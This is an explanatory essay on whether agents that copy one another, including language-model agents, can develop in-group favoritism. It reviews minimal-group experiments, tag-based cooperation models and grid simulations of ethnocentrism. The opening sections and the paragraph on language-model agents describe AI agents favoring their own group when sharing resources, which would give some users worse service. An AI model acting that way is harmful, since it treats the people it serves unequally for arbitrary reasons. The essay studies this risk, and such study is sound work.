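# Can in-group favoritism arise among AI agents that imitate one another?

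## What in-group favoritism is, and what would count as spontaneous

In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders who are alike in every relevant respect. People show it readily, even when an experimenter has just made up the groups. A newer question is whether artificial agents would also come to show it if they began with no preference and simply copied one another. An agent here is any program that interacts repeatedly with others and can change how it acts. It may run on a few hand-written rules or on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of human text to produce more like it. An agent's in-group is the agents that share its group, and its out-group is all the others. Cardiff University's *Could AI robots develop prejudice on their own?* (2018) brought the question to public notice by reporting a simulation in which agents copied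 their more successful peers.

The question matters in practice because AI agents now share work and resources. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems whose members negotiate over common resources and divide up workflows. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), each agent repeatedly decides whether to try for a resource of limited capacity, and the formation of tribes is one of the variables. If agents in such a system began to favor their own group when sharing information or computing time, some users would get worse service even though no one had chosen that. Inspecting each agent separately might not reveal the problem, because agents that each behave as their developers intend can still take part in harmful collective dynamics. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes this point and lists imitation as one of the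 channels. In teams that mix models from several developers, agents can often see the names of each other's model families, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies those names as a group cue.

### Favoritism and prejudice

In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, whatever the reason. Suppose an agent can give up to 10 points each, without losing any itself, to an in-group member, an out-group member, and a recipient who belongs to neither group. It gives the unattached recipient 5. If it gives the in-group member 7 and the out-group member 5, it likes its own group and has nothing against outsiders. If it gives them 5 and 3, it thinks less of outsiders but has no special liking for its own group. Both cases count as favoritism, and an observer who saw only the in-group and out-group awards couldn't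 distinguish them, because the gap is 2 points in each. Out-group prejudice is the lower opinion of outsiders, and it doesn't always affect treatment. An agent that thinks less of outsiders but gives nothing to anyone treats everyone alike.

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, insist on this distinction because models of favoritism had drawn attention away from models of prejudice. An experiment by Abbink and Harris (2019), reported in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, supports the distinction in people. They asked students at two Bangkok universities to divide 15,000 baht (about $500) among supporters of two rival political movements, people who backed neither, and themselves. About half of the partisans (52% in one camp, 45% in the other) gave their rivals less than they gave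 the neutrals. Other participants saw the camps only as "group A" and "group B". Of these, 59% in A and 54% in B still gave their own group more than people in neither group, mostly by a small margin, but 72% and 80% gave the other group exactly what they gave people in neither. So a label alone was enough to produce favoritism, but giving the other group less than neutrals seems to have required a real conflict. Abbink and Harris caution against generalizing the result to other societies and other kinds of division.

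### Minimal groups

The standard evidence that a group label alone can produce in-group favoritism comes from *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971). According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), the researchers planned to start with a situation they expected to be too bare to produce discrimination, then add elements until discrimination appeared, but it appeared in the starting situation.

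The participants were boys aged 14 and 15. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, they guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each boy his group, such as "overestimators" or "the Klee group". The boys believed the groups were based on their answers, but the experimenters had assigned them at random. Each boy next worked alone through a booklet, choosing payments for pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never award money to himself.

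The options were set up to separate different motives. In Otten's example, a boy might choose between giving 12 points to an in-group member and 11 to an out-group member, or giving them 11 and 9. The second option gives both recipients less but increases the in-group member's lead from one point to two. Tajfel and colleagues found that the boys favored their own group, and that the clearest influence on their choices was wanting the largest possible difference between the groups, even if their own group got fewer points as a result. The total for both recipients hardly mattered. Fairness also strongly influenced the choices, though short retellings tend to omit this finding.

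Arbitrary groups are a good test of this because they remove the usual explanations. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that the boys had no conflict of interest, no earlier hostility, no contact with one another, and no way to profit from favoring their own side. They might still have favored others who seemed to share their taste or judgment, but the favoritism remained in a later experiment that made the random assignment explicit. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) found favoritism between laboratory-made groups in every country studied, with 1,850 participants in all. Those participants had first competed against the other group for a bonus, however, so their groups were not minimal in the strict sense.

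Critics have long suspected that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. *Manufacturing Pessimism* repeats this criticism and adds that the booklets presented participants with the contrast between groups but withheld the information they would normally use to decide, such as merit or need. Tajfel and Turner had already replied that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. They also argued that if a hint can set off competition between groups so easily, that ease needs to be explained.

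A more important weakness here is that human participants have a lifetime of experience with families, teams and nations. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) note in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* that habits learned from this experience could produce the effect in the laboratory without any inborn tendency to take sides. The 1971 experimenters had themselves discussed a general norm of behavior toward out-groups that prevails in some societies. Experimenters cannot raise a human being without groups to test whether the tendency is inborn, but they can at least control the experience of artificial agents.

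### A game in which giving costs something

The boys gave away money that wasn't theirs, but in most simulations of group bias, agents give at their own expense. These simulations use the donation game, in which one agent can give up an amount c to provide another with a larger benefit b. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the game with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3, and both agents decide at the same time. Each entry is the payoff of the agent whose choice is on the left.

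| | The other gives | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuses** | 3 | 0 |

If the other agent gives, refusing earns 3 instead of 2. If the other agent refuses, refusing earns 0 instead of −1. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, so a selfish agent that will not meet its partner again and has no reputation to protect never gives. Two such agents earn 0 each, though they would earn 2 each if both gave.

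If every agent refuses to give, there is no favoritism. For favoritism to appear in this game, something must make giving benefit the giver within the group but not between groups, and any proposed mechanism has to explain both. Suppose two large groups of equal size have members who meet at random. If everyone gives to everyone, each agent earns 2 per meeting. If everyone gives only within their own group, half of all meetings are between groups and yield nothing, so the average drops to 1. That is still better than universal refusal, which is one reason favoritism can spread where general kindness cannot.

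### Two kinds of imitation

Imitation means taking over another agent's behavior or strategy. It comes in two kinds, which differ in what makes a behavior worth copying.

With payoff-biased copying, agents are more likely to copy those that have earned more. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) analyzes a common version, in which an agent compares its latest payoff with that of another agent drawn at random. If the other agent earned more, the first adopts its strategy with a probability equal to the difference between their payoffs divided by the largest difference the game allows. In the game above, the largest difference is 4. An agent that gave, got nothing back and earned −1 will therefore certainly copy a refuser that earned 3. A refuser that earned 0 will switch to giving with probability one half when compared with a giver that earned 2.

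Conformity means copying what others do, regardless of what they gained from it. Suppose an agent watches ten others, and seven of them refuse to help outsiders. If it copies one of the ten at random, it has a 70% chance of becoming a refuser, and such copying leaves the shares in the population unchanged on average. Researchers on cultural evolution often use a stricter definition, which *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* spells out, in which the learner must join a 70% majority more than 70% of the time. The majority tends to grow only when learners copy it disproportionately in this way.

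*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) models populations that mix payoff-biased copying with conformity. In a dilemma like the donation game, pure payoff-biased copying eliminates giving. Once strict conformity is strong enough, whatever behavior is already common can persist, even if it yields a lower payoff. Conformity could therefore preserve a group bias that benefits nobody, or just as well preserve even-handedness.

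### Why copying success resembles breeding

Many of the models that bear on the question describe reproduction: agents that do well leave more offspring. They are relevant to imitation because payoff-biased copying leads to the same equation. Let p be the share of givers in a large population, G their average payoff, R the average payoff of refusers, and D the largest possible payoff difference. A giver and a refuser come together at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Whichever of them earned less may switch, with a probability proportional to the difference, so the switches in the two directions net out to the difference between the averages:

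dp/dt = p(1 − p)(G − R) / D

Now suppose that agents breed in proportion to their payoffs while the population size stays fixed. The share of givers then changes at the rate p times the amount by which G exceeds the population's average payoff. That average is pG + (1 − p)R, so the rate is p(1 − p)(G − R). This is the same expression as before without D, which only sets the speed. Biologists call this the replicator equation. When half the population gives, G is 0.5 and R is 1.5, and the share of givers falls by about 6 percentage points by the time each agent has had, on average, one chance to copy. Whitaker and colleagues accordingly describe the reproductive step in their simulation as a way of learning from others.

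Fontanari derives the match only for very large populations in which anyone can meet anyone, and shows that it fails if the probability of copying is not proportional to the payoff difference. The match also covers only strategies. A child in these models usually inherits its parent's color as well as its behavior, whereas a blue agent that copies a red agent's behavior may well stay blue. If favoritism in a model depends on color and behavior being passed on together, it may not arise when agents copy instead of breed.

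If p is zero, the equation gives no change. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) states the general rule that a strategy absent at the start stays absent. Faithful copying can therefore spread a bias only if at least one agent already has it.

### A test for spontaneous bias

Group bias among agents counts as spontaneous if it arises under four conditions. The tags, which are visible marks such as a color or a number, must be arbitrary and have no effect on ability or payoff. If red agents were better partners, seeking them out would be good judgment rather than bias. The groups must be equal in size, wealth and position, so that neither has a reason for caution that the other lacks. The agents must be unbiased at the start, which researchers can check with a trial before any interaction. They must not acquire bias from training data.

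Favoritism can start, spread and persist for different reasons, even within a single population, so each stage needs its own explanation. Suppose a few red agents stop giving to blues after happening to meet several in a row that refused to give. Other reds see that these agents keep more by not giving, and copy them. The blues then stop giving to reds. Soon an agent that gives to the other group loses 1 each time and gets nothing back, so the division holds even if agents stop copying one another. Chance started this bias, imitation spread it and the payoffs maintain it. Before attributing any of the bias to imitation, an experimenter has to run the same population with copying switched off and see whether the bias still grows.

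How many of the four conditions an agent can meet depends on how it was built. Agents that follow hand-written rules can meet all four, since their designer decides everything they begin with. But the designer also decides which strategies are possible. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, every agent began with a prejudice level of zero, and higher levels entered through mutation, a small random change during copying. Such results show which of the available strategies wins, but they cannot show that agents would have come up with prejudice on their own.

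Reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to increase a reward, come closer to that. Köster and colleagues started theirs from neural networks with random weights, the numerical settings that turn what an agent sees into what it does. The agents received raw pixels, and color did not affect reward, so nobody had told them that color marked a group. They too can satisfy all four conditions. But they learn from their own reward, so unless they also copy one another, a bias among them is evidence about learning from experience and provides little evidence about imitation.

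For agents built on language models, an experimenter can make the tags arbitrary and the groups equal. The other two conditions can't be met, because the models have learned from human text, which is full of group loyalty. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports favoritism from a group label alone. The best available substitute is to measure the bias before the agents have seen anyone act, then measure how much it changes after they watch the others. Only the change can count as learned from one another, and even the agents' readiness to follow a group's example may come from the human text.

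## Tag-based cooperation: helping those who carry the same tag

In the donation game, giving dies out when agents copy successful agents, unless help goes mostly to other givers. Agents can use a tag to direct help to other givers, provided that they copy the tag together with the rule for using it. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates this idea. Its agents remember nothing, know nothing about how others have behaved, and seldom meet the same partner twice, so neither repayment nor reputation can explain any help they give.

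### The algorithm

Each of the 100 agents has two numbers. Its tag lies between 0 and 1 and is visible to everyone. Its tolerance is the largest difference in tags at which it will still help. An agent with tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.05, for example, helps any agent whose tag lies between 0.35 and 0.45. Both numbers are random at the start. Each generation then has three steps:

1. Every agent gets three chances to donate, each time to an agent drawn at random. It donates if the difference between the two tags is less than or equal to its own tolerance. A donation costs the giver 0.1 and brings the recipient 1.
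2. Every agent compares its total score with that of one other random agent. If the other scored higher, it adopts the other's tag and tolerance.
3. Mutation gives each agent a 10% chance of a new random tag. Separately, each agent has a 10% chance of a small random change in tolerance, typically about 0.01 up or down. A tolerance that would fall below zero stops at zero.

Riolo and colleagues present the second step as reproduction but note that it can equally describe learning in a fixed population. On that reading, it is an unusually complete form of payoff-biased copying, because the copier adopts the other agent's group as well as its behavior.

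Agents donated at 73.6% of their opportunities over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each. Their average tolerance was only 0.019, so a typical agent helped others whose tags were within about 2% of the tag scale of its own. The agents started with random tags and tolerances, which gave an average tolerance of 0.5 and a donation rate of about two thirds. Less tolerant agents then spread, because they received donations from tolerant agents and donated less often themselves. By generation 70 of a typical run, the average tolerance had dropped to 0.020 and the donation rate to 43%. The donation rate recovered when small groups with nearly identical tags began to grow.

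### Three rounds with four agents

We can work through this by hand with four agents. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each agent gets one chance to donate to each of the others, with the same cost and benefit as in the simulation.

| Agent | Tag | Tolerance | Gives to | Receives from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | B | B, D | 1.9 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.02 | A | A, D | 1.9 |
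| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | nobody | D | 1.0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.60 | A, B, C | nobody | −0.3 |

D is the most generous and earns the least. A and B do best because they help each other and also receive help from D. Suppose C now compares itself with A, and D compares itself with B. C copies A's tag of 0.30, D copies B's tag of 0.31, and both copy the tolerance of 0.02.

In the second round, all four tags lie within 0.01 of one another. Each agent gives to the other three and scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. The number of donations rises from 5 to 12.

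Then a mutation lowers D's tolerance to 0.005. D still gives to B, which has the same tag, but no longer gives to A and C. They continue to give to D. In the third round D scores 2.9 and B scores 2.7, while A and C score 1.7 each. If A and C compare themselves with D, they adopt its tag and its low tolerance. All four agents would then have the tag 0.31, so they would all give to one another again, although three of the four would have become less tolerant.

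Clusters in the full simulation go through the same stages. A new cluster becomes dominant when it holds about 75–80% of the population. At that point 79% of its members have exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97% do, because members that give to the common tag without receiving from it drop out. Average tolerance in the cluster then rises slowly from 0.010 to 0.027, because few agents with nearby tags are there to exploit the more generous members. Eventually a less tolerant mutant with a similar tag appears and founds the next cluster. In the typical run this happened at generations 226 and 356, and each time the donation rate fell sharply and then recovered.

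Agents need enough meetings to find others like themselves. With one or two chances to donate per generation, the donation rate stayed below 5%, and with ten it reached 79.2%. The ceiling is about 81%, because a tenth of the agents get a new tag every generation, and both agents have kept theirs in only about 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Raising the cost of donating to 0.3 made almost no difference, but the donation rate fell to 24.7% at 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6.

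### What happens when agents may refuse

Because tolerance cannot fall below zero, two agents with identical tags always donate to each other. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, pointed out that most agents in a mature cluster therefore had no choice but to donate. When they repeated the simulation but let tolerance fall to minus one millionth, at which an agent gives to nobody, the donation rate dropped to 1.48%. Agents with the same tag now faced the ordinary donation game, and those that took without giving earned more and spread. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that the model's rules had required cooperation based on similarity, so the simulation could not count as evidence for it.

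In their reply, Riolo and colleagues confirmed the collapse but attributed it to a mutation bias in the altered version, which often produced agents that never donate. When they weakened that bias, cooperation returned. Cooperation also emerged when they added a separate on-off trait for never donating, though its extent depended on many factors. They argued that their critics had confused the stability of a single group with the amount of cooperation in the whole population. Any one group can be invaded, but another with a new tag may then grow. They also denied having built cooperation into the model, because even the original version produces little of it when agents have few meetings or donating has a high cost. This shows only that forced giving is not enough on its own, and does not answer the criticism that the high donation rate depended on it. They gave no donation rates for the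 new versions, so it is hard to judge how easily cooperation survives once agents can refuse to donate.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the simulation independently and varied its rules. When agents donated only if the tag difference was strictly less than their tolerance, donation vanished in every setting. When every agent instead had a fixed tolerance of zero, and so could help only exact matches, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than before. Adding a little noise to each copied tag cut the rate from 73.7% to 4.0%. Almost no donations passed between agents with different tags. The simulation therefore shows that exact copies can keep up cooperation when they have to help one another, but it provides little evidence about helping those who are merely similar.

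In the version with zero tolerance, the first group can form through random copying. At the start no two agents have the same tag, so nobody helps anybody and all scores are zero. If a coin toss settles ties, some agents copy others by chance, and the first matching pairs appear. Copying more successful agents can then enlarge a group. If tied agents keep their own tags, which is the rule that best reproduces the 2001 figures, the donation rate at three meetings per generation stays at zero.

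### The cycle in equations

Traulsen and Schuster, in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, reduce the simulation to two tags, red and blue, and two levels of tolerance. Tolerant agents give to everyone, and intolerant agents give only to their own color. Both partners in a meeting decide whether to give. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent on the left earns:

| | Tolerant red | Tolerant blue | Intolerant red | Intolerant blue |
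|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tolerant red** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Tolerant blue** | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Intolerant red** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Intolerant blue** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of tolerant reds and tolerant blues in the population, and p₃ and p₄ the shares of intolerant reds and intolerant blues. The average payoffs of the two kinds of red agent are:

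Tolerant: Π₁ = (b − c)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − cp₄

Intolerant: Π₃ = (b − c)(p₁ + p₃) + bp₂

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

Π₃ − Π₁ = c(p₂ + p₄)

Intolerant reds therefore earn more than tolerant reds by the cost of giving multiplied by the share of blues, which is the money they save by not helping blues. If the blues die out, tolerant and intolerant reds earn the same.

The shares then change according to the replicator equation, with one addition. In each time step, a small fraction ε of intolerant agents become tolerant without changing color. If Π̄ is the average payoff in the population, the equations for the reds are:

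New p₁ = p₁ + p₁(Π₁ − Π̄) + εp₃

New p₃ = p₃ + p₃(Π₃ − Π̄) − εp₃

The equations for the blues have the same form. If ε is zero, one color normally takes over and stays dominant. If ε is small but positive, tolerance slowly builds up in the winning color until the other can return. Suppose almost everyone is red and a share x of the reds are intolerant. A rare intolerant blue gets b from each tolerant red it meets and gives nothing, so it earns b(1 − x) on average. The reds earn b − c. The blue does better if x is below c/b, which in this example requires more than 90% of the reds to be tolerant. The intolerant blues then take over and gradually become tolerant, until intolerant reds can invade.

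For small ε, doubling ε doubles the frequency of the cycle. With ε = 0.01, the colors stop replacing each other once the cost exceeds about 0.66, because the dominant color becomes intolerant again in time to stop another color's invasion.

The 2001 simulation has no explicit ε, but preventing tolerance from falling below zero has the same effect. When Traulsen and Schuster reran it, 50.0% of tolerance mutations raised tolerance and only 39.8% lowered it, because of this limit. The periods of rising tolerance therefore come from how mutation works, even though higher tolerance never earns an agent more.

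### The green-beard problem

The dispute over forced giving repeats an older one in biology. *Selfish genetic elements* defines a green-beard gene as one that gives its carriers a visible label, lets them recognize the label in others, and makes them help those who have it. William Hamilton proposed the idea as a thought experiment, and Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of a label. The idea's weakness is that an individual who has the beard but doesn't help others still receives help. Such cheats spread until the beard no longer identifies helpers.

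One solution is to make the tag and the help inseparable. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) mentions a social amoeba in which adhesion between cells is both the tag and the help, so cheating is impossible. Software also makes it possible to compare the decision rules themselves. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two learning programs each see a number that measures how differently they decide. A program that becomes less willing to cooperate also becomes less similar to its partner, which then cooperates less. Even so, programs that started from random settings usually learned not to cooperate. They reached partial cooperation only after training to cooperate with copies of themselves and to exploit randomly generated opponents. Whitaker and colleagues also tie the tag to behavior, by using an agent's level of prejudice as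 its tag.

The other solution is for helpers to keep moving to new tags. Traulsen and Nowak model this with K tags. Each tag has helpers, which give only to agents with the same tag, and cheats, which give to nobody. The agents use payoff-biased copying, one comparison at a time. In one run with 50 agents, red helpers filled the population until red cheats invaded after about 1,200 comparisons. Blue helpers were established by about 4,500 comparisons, and blue cheats invaded at about 6,000.

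Whether helpers or cheats are more common over the long run depends on the random changes that occur alongside copying. Let u be the rate of changes that affect only whether an agent helps, and v the rate of changes that affect both its helping and its tag. Helpers are more common if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

A red helper can become a red cheat through a change in helping alone, and it then exploits the helpers around it. When tag and helping change together, a red cheat can become a blue helper, which the remaining red cheats cannot exploit. Traulsen and Nowak derive the condition for large populations in which payoffs influence copying only weakly and random changes are rare.

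If separate genes determine tag and behavior, both seldom change at once. With ten genes for the tag, one for behavior, and a mutation rate of one in a thousand per gene, the benefit would have to be about 200 times the cost. Cultural learners may do much better, because someone who gives up on cooperation among reds might just as easily try it among blues. If every combination of tag and behavior is an equally likely next choice, v is K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes

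b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1)

With two tags, the benefit of helping must be more than three times the cost, but with five tags, one and a half times is enough. Helpers can escape cheats that exploit them only if they can change tags, so they cannot escape if an experimenter assigns each agent a permanent color.

A successful tag also tends to eliminate the variety that protects helpers, because once everyone has the same tag, it no longer separates helpers from cheats. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) calls this Crozier's paradox. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) analyzes how much new variety cooperation needs when recognition is imperfect. In its model, a tag is a position on a grid of possible traits. A helper gives with probability e^(−αd) to an agent d steps away,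 and cheats never give. If α is 0.5, a helper gives to an agent one step away 61% of the time, and if α is 3, only 5% of the time.

Kroumi proves that the more closely tags must match before agents help, the smaller the benefit needed to favor cooperation, so helping only exact matches works best. Cooperation becomes much harder when tags mutate very rarely, and frequent changes in behavior also hinder it. Although cooperation needs a supply of new tags, agents must still copy most tags exactly. Cooperation collapsed when Edmonds and Hales added noise to every copied tag, because no copy then matched its original, whereas most of Kroumi's agents inherit their tags intact.

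### Favoritism as the only choice available

In these models, agents with no memory can keep helping one another by discriminating on an arbitrary tag, at least while something keeps cheats in check. The models are weaker evidence that favoritism arises spontaneously. In the 2001 simulation, an agent could help everyone or only those with tags close to its own, but no tolerance value made it help agents with distant tags while refusing those with similar ones. So the designers had already chosen whom agents could favor, and copying determined how narrow the favoritism became. Most agents also discriminated to some extent from the first generation. One cluster generally dominated, so the population did not usually divide into lasting rival groups. Many of the outsiders were agents whose tags had just mutated.

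*Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* adds agents that help only those with a different tag. In a population where everyone has the same tag and helps only its own kind, such an agent receives help from everyone without helping anyone, so it spreads like a green-beard cheat. Mixing the two kinds of agent makes the shares of the tags swing widely, in some cases indefinitely. Favoritism is therefore not guaranteed to win when agents can also prefer those with a different tag.

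McAvity and colleagues gave their agents even more freedom. Each agent had a separate response to every tag and never compared a partner's tag with its own, so it could help any combination of groups. When the cost of helping was less than a quarter of the benefit, the survivors still helped only agents with their own tag. But these agents lived on a grid, where they met only their neighbors and copied the most successful of them. Clusters of agents with the same tag and behavior could therefore form even though no rule made agents favor their own tag.

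## Ethnocentrism on a grid, by reproduction and by imitation

The best-known simulation of group bias places agents on a grid, where they deal only with their neighbors. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod presented it in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Their agents can treat their own color in one way and all other colors in another, so they have more freedom than the agents of 2001, which could not refuse an exact match. Two choices with two options each give four strategies:

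| Strategy | Toward its own color | Toward other colors |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Gives | Refuses |
| Universal cooperator | Gives | Gives |
| Universal defector | Refuses | Refuses |
| Traitor | Refuses | Gives |

### One cycle of the simulation

The grid has 50 × 50 sites, and its edges wrap around so that every site has four neighbors. It starts empty. Each agent has one of four colors, and Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, describe the cycle that follows:

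1. **Arrival.** One agent with a random color and a random strategy settles on an empty site.
2. **Interaction.** Every agent starts the cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing and plays the donation game once with each neighbor. Giving lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving raises it by 3.
3. **Reproduction.** Agents take turns in random order. Each has a child with the probability it has reached, provided that a neighboring site is empty. The child inherits the color and both choices, but each of these three traits has a 0.5% chance of mutating.
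4. **Death.** Every agent has a 10% chance of dying, which frees sites for others.

If the strategies were equally successful, each would make up about a quarter of the population. Over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles, 75% of agents were ethnocentric, 15% were universal cooperators, 8% were universal defectors and 2% were traitors. Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the size of the grid, the length of the run, the number of colors and the amount an agent loses by giving, and the shares changed little.

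These shares also give a rough estimate of how often agents cooperate. About 80% of encounters in the model are between neighbors of the same color. About 90% of agents give to their own color and 17% give to other colors, so if the strategies are evenly spread, agents give about 75% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.17).

### Payoffs at a border

Suppose a straight border separates a red cluster from a blue one, and every site is full. An agent at the border has three neighbors of its own color and one of the other. If agents in its cluster cooperate with one another, its exchanges with the three neighbors of its own color add 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 points to the 12 it started with. The rest of its score depends on its exchange with the neighbor across the border.

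| Red cluster | Blue cluster | Red agent's chance of reproducing | Blue agent's chance of reproducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Universal cooperators | 21% | 17% |
| Ethnocentric | Universal defectors | 18% | 12% |
| Ethnocentric | Ethnocentric | 18% | 18% |
| Universal cooperators | Universal defectors | 17% | 15% |
| Universal cooperators | Universal cooperators | 20% | 20% |

When an agent at the border dies, the neighbor with the highest chance of reproducing usually fills the site. Ethnocentric agents therefore gain ground on universal cooperators, whose help they receive without helping in return, and on defectors, which get no help from one another. Two clusters of universal cooperators do better than two ethnocentric clusters, but a cluster of universal cooperators loses ground when it borders an ethnocentric one.

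Defectors are more dangerous inside a cluster of their own color. A red agent that mutates into a defector among red ethnocentric agents receives four gifts and gives none, which raises its chance of reproducing to 24% and lowers each neighbor's to 17%. But its children settle beside it and also give nothing. Once defectors are surrounded by other defectors, their chance falls back to 12%, and neighboring clusters can displace them.

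### Free riders or outsiders

Hammond and Axelrod attributed the success of ethnocentric agents to how they deal with free riders. An ethnocentric cluster gives nothing to defectors of another color, whereas universal cooperators support them. The rival explanation is that ethnocentric agents win by exploiting universal cooperators of other colors. Mouri and Shultz (2015) summarize the earlier simulations this way in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*.

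Simulations that allow only some of the strategies can distinguish between the two explanations. The numbers below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles.

| Strategies allowed | Average number of agents |
|---|---|
| Ethnocentric and universal cooperators | 1,369 and 257 |
| Universal cooperators and universal defectors | 1,517 and 143 |
| Ethnocentric and universal defectors | 1,414 and 157 |

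Even without free riders, ethnocentric agents outnumber universal cooperators by more than five to one. Universal cooperators also limit the number of defectors at least as well as ethnocentric agents do. This is expected from the payoffs at the borders between universal cooperators and defectors, where the cooperators reproduce faster (17% against 15%) even while giving to the defectors.

The timing also supports the exploitation explanation. Ethnocentric agents pull ahead around cycle 300, when the grid fills up and clusters of different colors start to collide. Before that, most agents meet only their own color, so ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators behave identically. Universal cooperators had a clear early lead in 16 of 50 runs, ethnocentric agents led early in another 16, and the remaining 18 were close. Ethnocentric agents finished ahead in all 50. Making the first 20 arrivals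 universal cooperators strengthened their early position but did not change the final result.

### Color as a sign of family

Children usually inherit their parent's color and settle nearby, so neighbors with the same color are likely to be related. Two such neighbors have an 89% chance of descending from the same arrival, and related neighbors share a color 95% of the time. An ethnocentric agent therefore gives mostly to relatives, which probably have the same strategy, and seldom refuses to give to one.

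Agents that can recognize relatives directly largely replace ethnocentric ones. In simulations with both kinds, agents that gave only to relatives made up 76% of the population and ethnocentric agents 16%. Favoring one's own color succeeds in the original model because agents have no better way to recognize relatives.

Cooperation on the grid does not depend on group bias. When agents have no colors, about 80% of them cooperate, because they live among their relatives. If the same agents meet partners at random four times per cycle, only about 3% cooperate. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) shows that removing the groups from Hammond and Axelrod's model increases cooperation, and that the model's results are sensitive to assumptions about geography.

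All this makes it doubtful that the result carries over to agents that copy their neighbors' behavior but keep their own color.

### Copying behavior while keeping one's color

*Imitating the winner leads to discrimination* (Jensen and Bornholdt, 2017) simulates this situation with 10,000 agents that fill a 100 × 100 grid. Each agent is permanently blue or green and follows one of four rules: give to everyone, to nobody, only to blues or only to greens. The last two rules are tied to a color, so a green agent that copies "give only to blues" from a blue neighbor will not give to its own group.

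Giving costs 1 and brings the recipient b. At each step, one random agent reconsiders its strategy. With a probability of 0.001 it picks a new one at random, and otherwise it copies one of its four neighbors. The chance of copying a neighbor with payoff p is proportional to

e^(wp)

where w is the selection pressure, or how strongly agents prefer successful models. Suppose one neighbor has earned 10 more than another. If w is 0.1, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to copy the richer one. If w is 1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

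All agents start as universal defectors. When w is low and b is greater than 4 (the number of neighbors), nearly everyone ends up giving to everyone. But once w exceeds roughly 0.03, discrimination takes over. In whole regions of the grid, agents of both colors give to one color only. In a region that favors blues, the blue agents show in-group favoritism and the green agents favor the out-group. Jensen and Bornholdt call this a hierarchy and compare it with experiments in which members of low-status human groups preferred the high-status group.

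A small example shows why such a rule can spread. Suppose b is 8 and every agent has two blue and two green neighbors, all following the same rule:

| Rule | A blue agent earns | A green agent earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to everyone | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Give only to one's own color | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Give only to blues | 30 | −2 | 14 |

Giving only to blues halves the average payoff compared with giving to everyone, but blues who follow this rule have the highest payoffs because they receive four gifts and give two. If agents copy the neighbor with the highest payoff, they copy these blues and ignore the greens who follow the same rule and have low payoffs. Giving only to one's own color doesn't produce agents with such high payoffs. Jensen and Bornholdt conclude that own-color favoritism would have no advantage under this kind of copying, though they didn't test this in a simulation.

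Each green agent would earn 2 more by refusing everyone. They keep giving to blues because they copy rich neighbors without checking whether the behavior benefits an agent of their own color. So in this model, imitation both spreads and maintains the bias.

### Why a larger benefit does not restore equal treatment

Jensen and Bornholdt also analyze a simpler case that can be solved exactly. The agents stand in a line, and all are blue except one green agent in the middle. Those to the left of some point give to everyone, and those to the right give only to blues. There is no mutation, so the boundary between the two strategies moves only when an agent next to it copies the other side. Far from the green agent, both strategies amount to the same behavior, and the boundary drifts at random. Near the green agent, the payoffs differ and the boundary is more likely to move one way than the other.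 In the long run, the odds that discrimination prevails around the green agent are

P(discrimination) / P(full cooperation) = e^(2w) / (tanh(wb) + 1)

The numerator grows with the cost that blue agents save by refusing to help the green one. The denominator reflects the benefit that the green agent loses, which makes others less likely to copy it. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the denominator never exceeds 2. Once the green agent's payoff is so low that nobody copies it, lowering the payoff more has no further effect.

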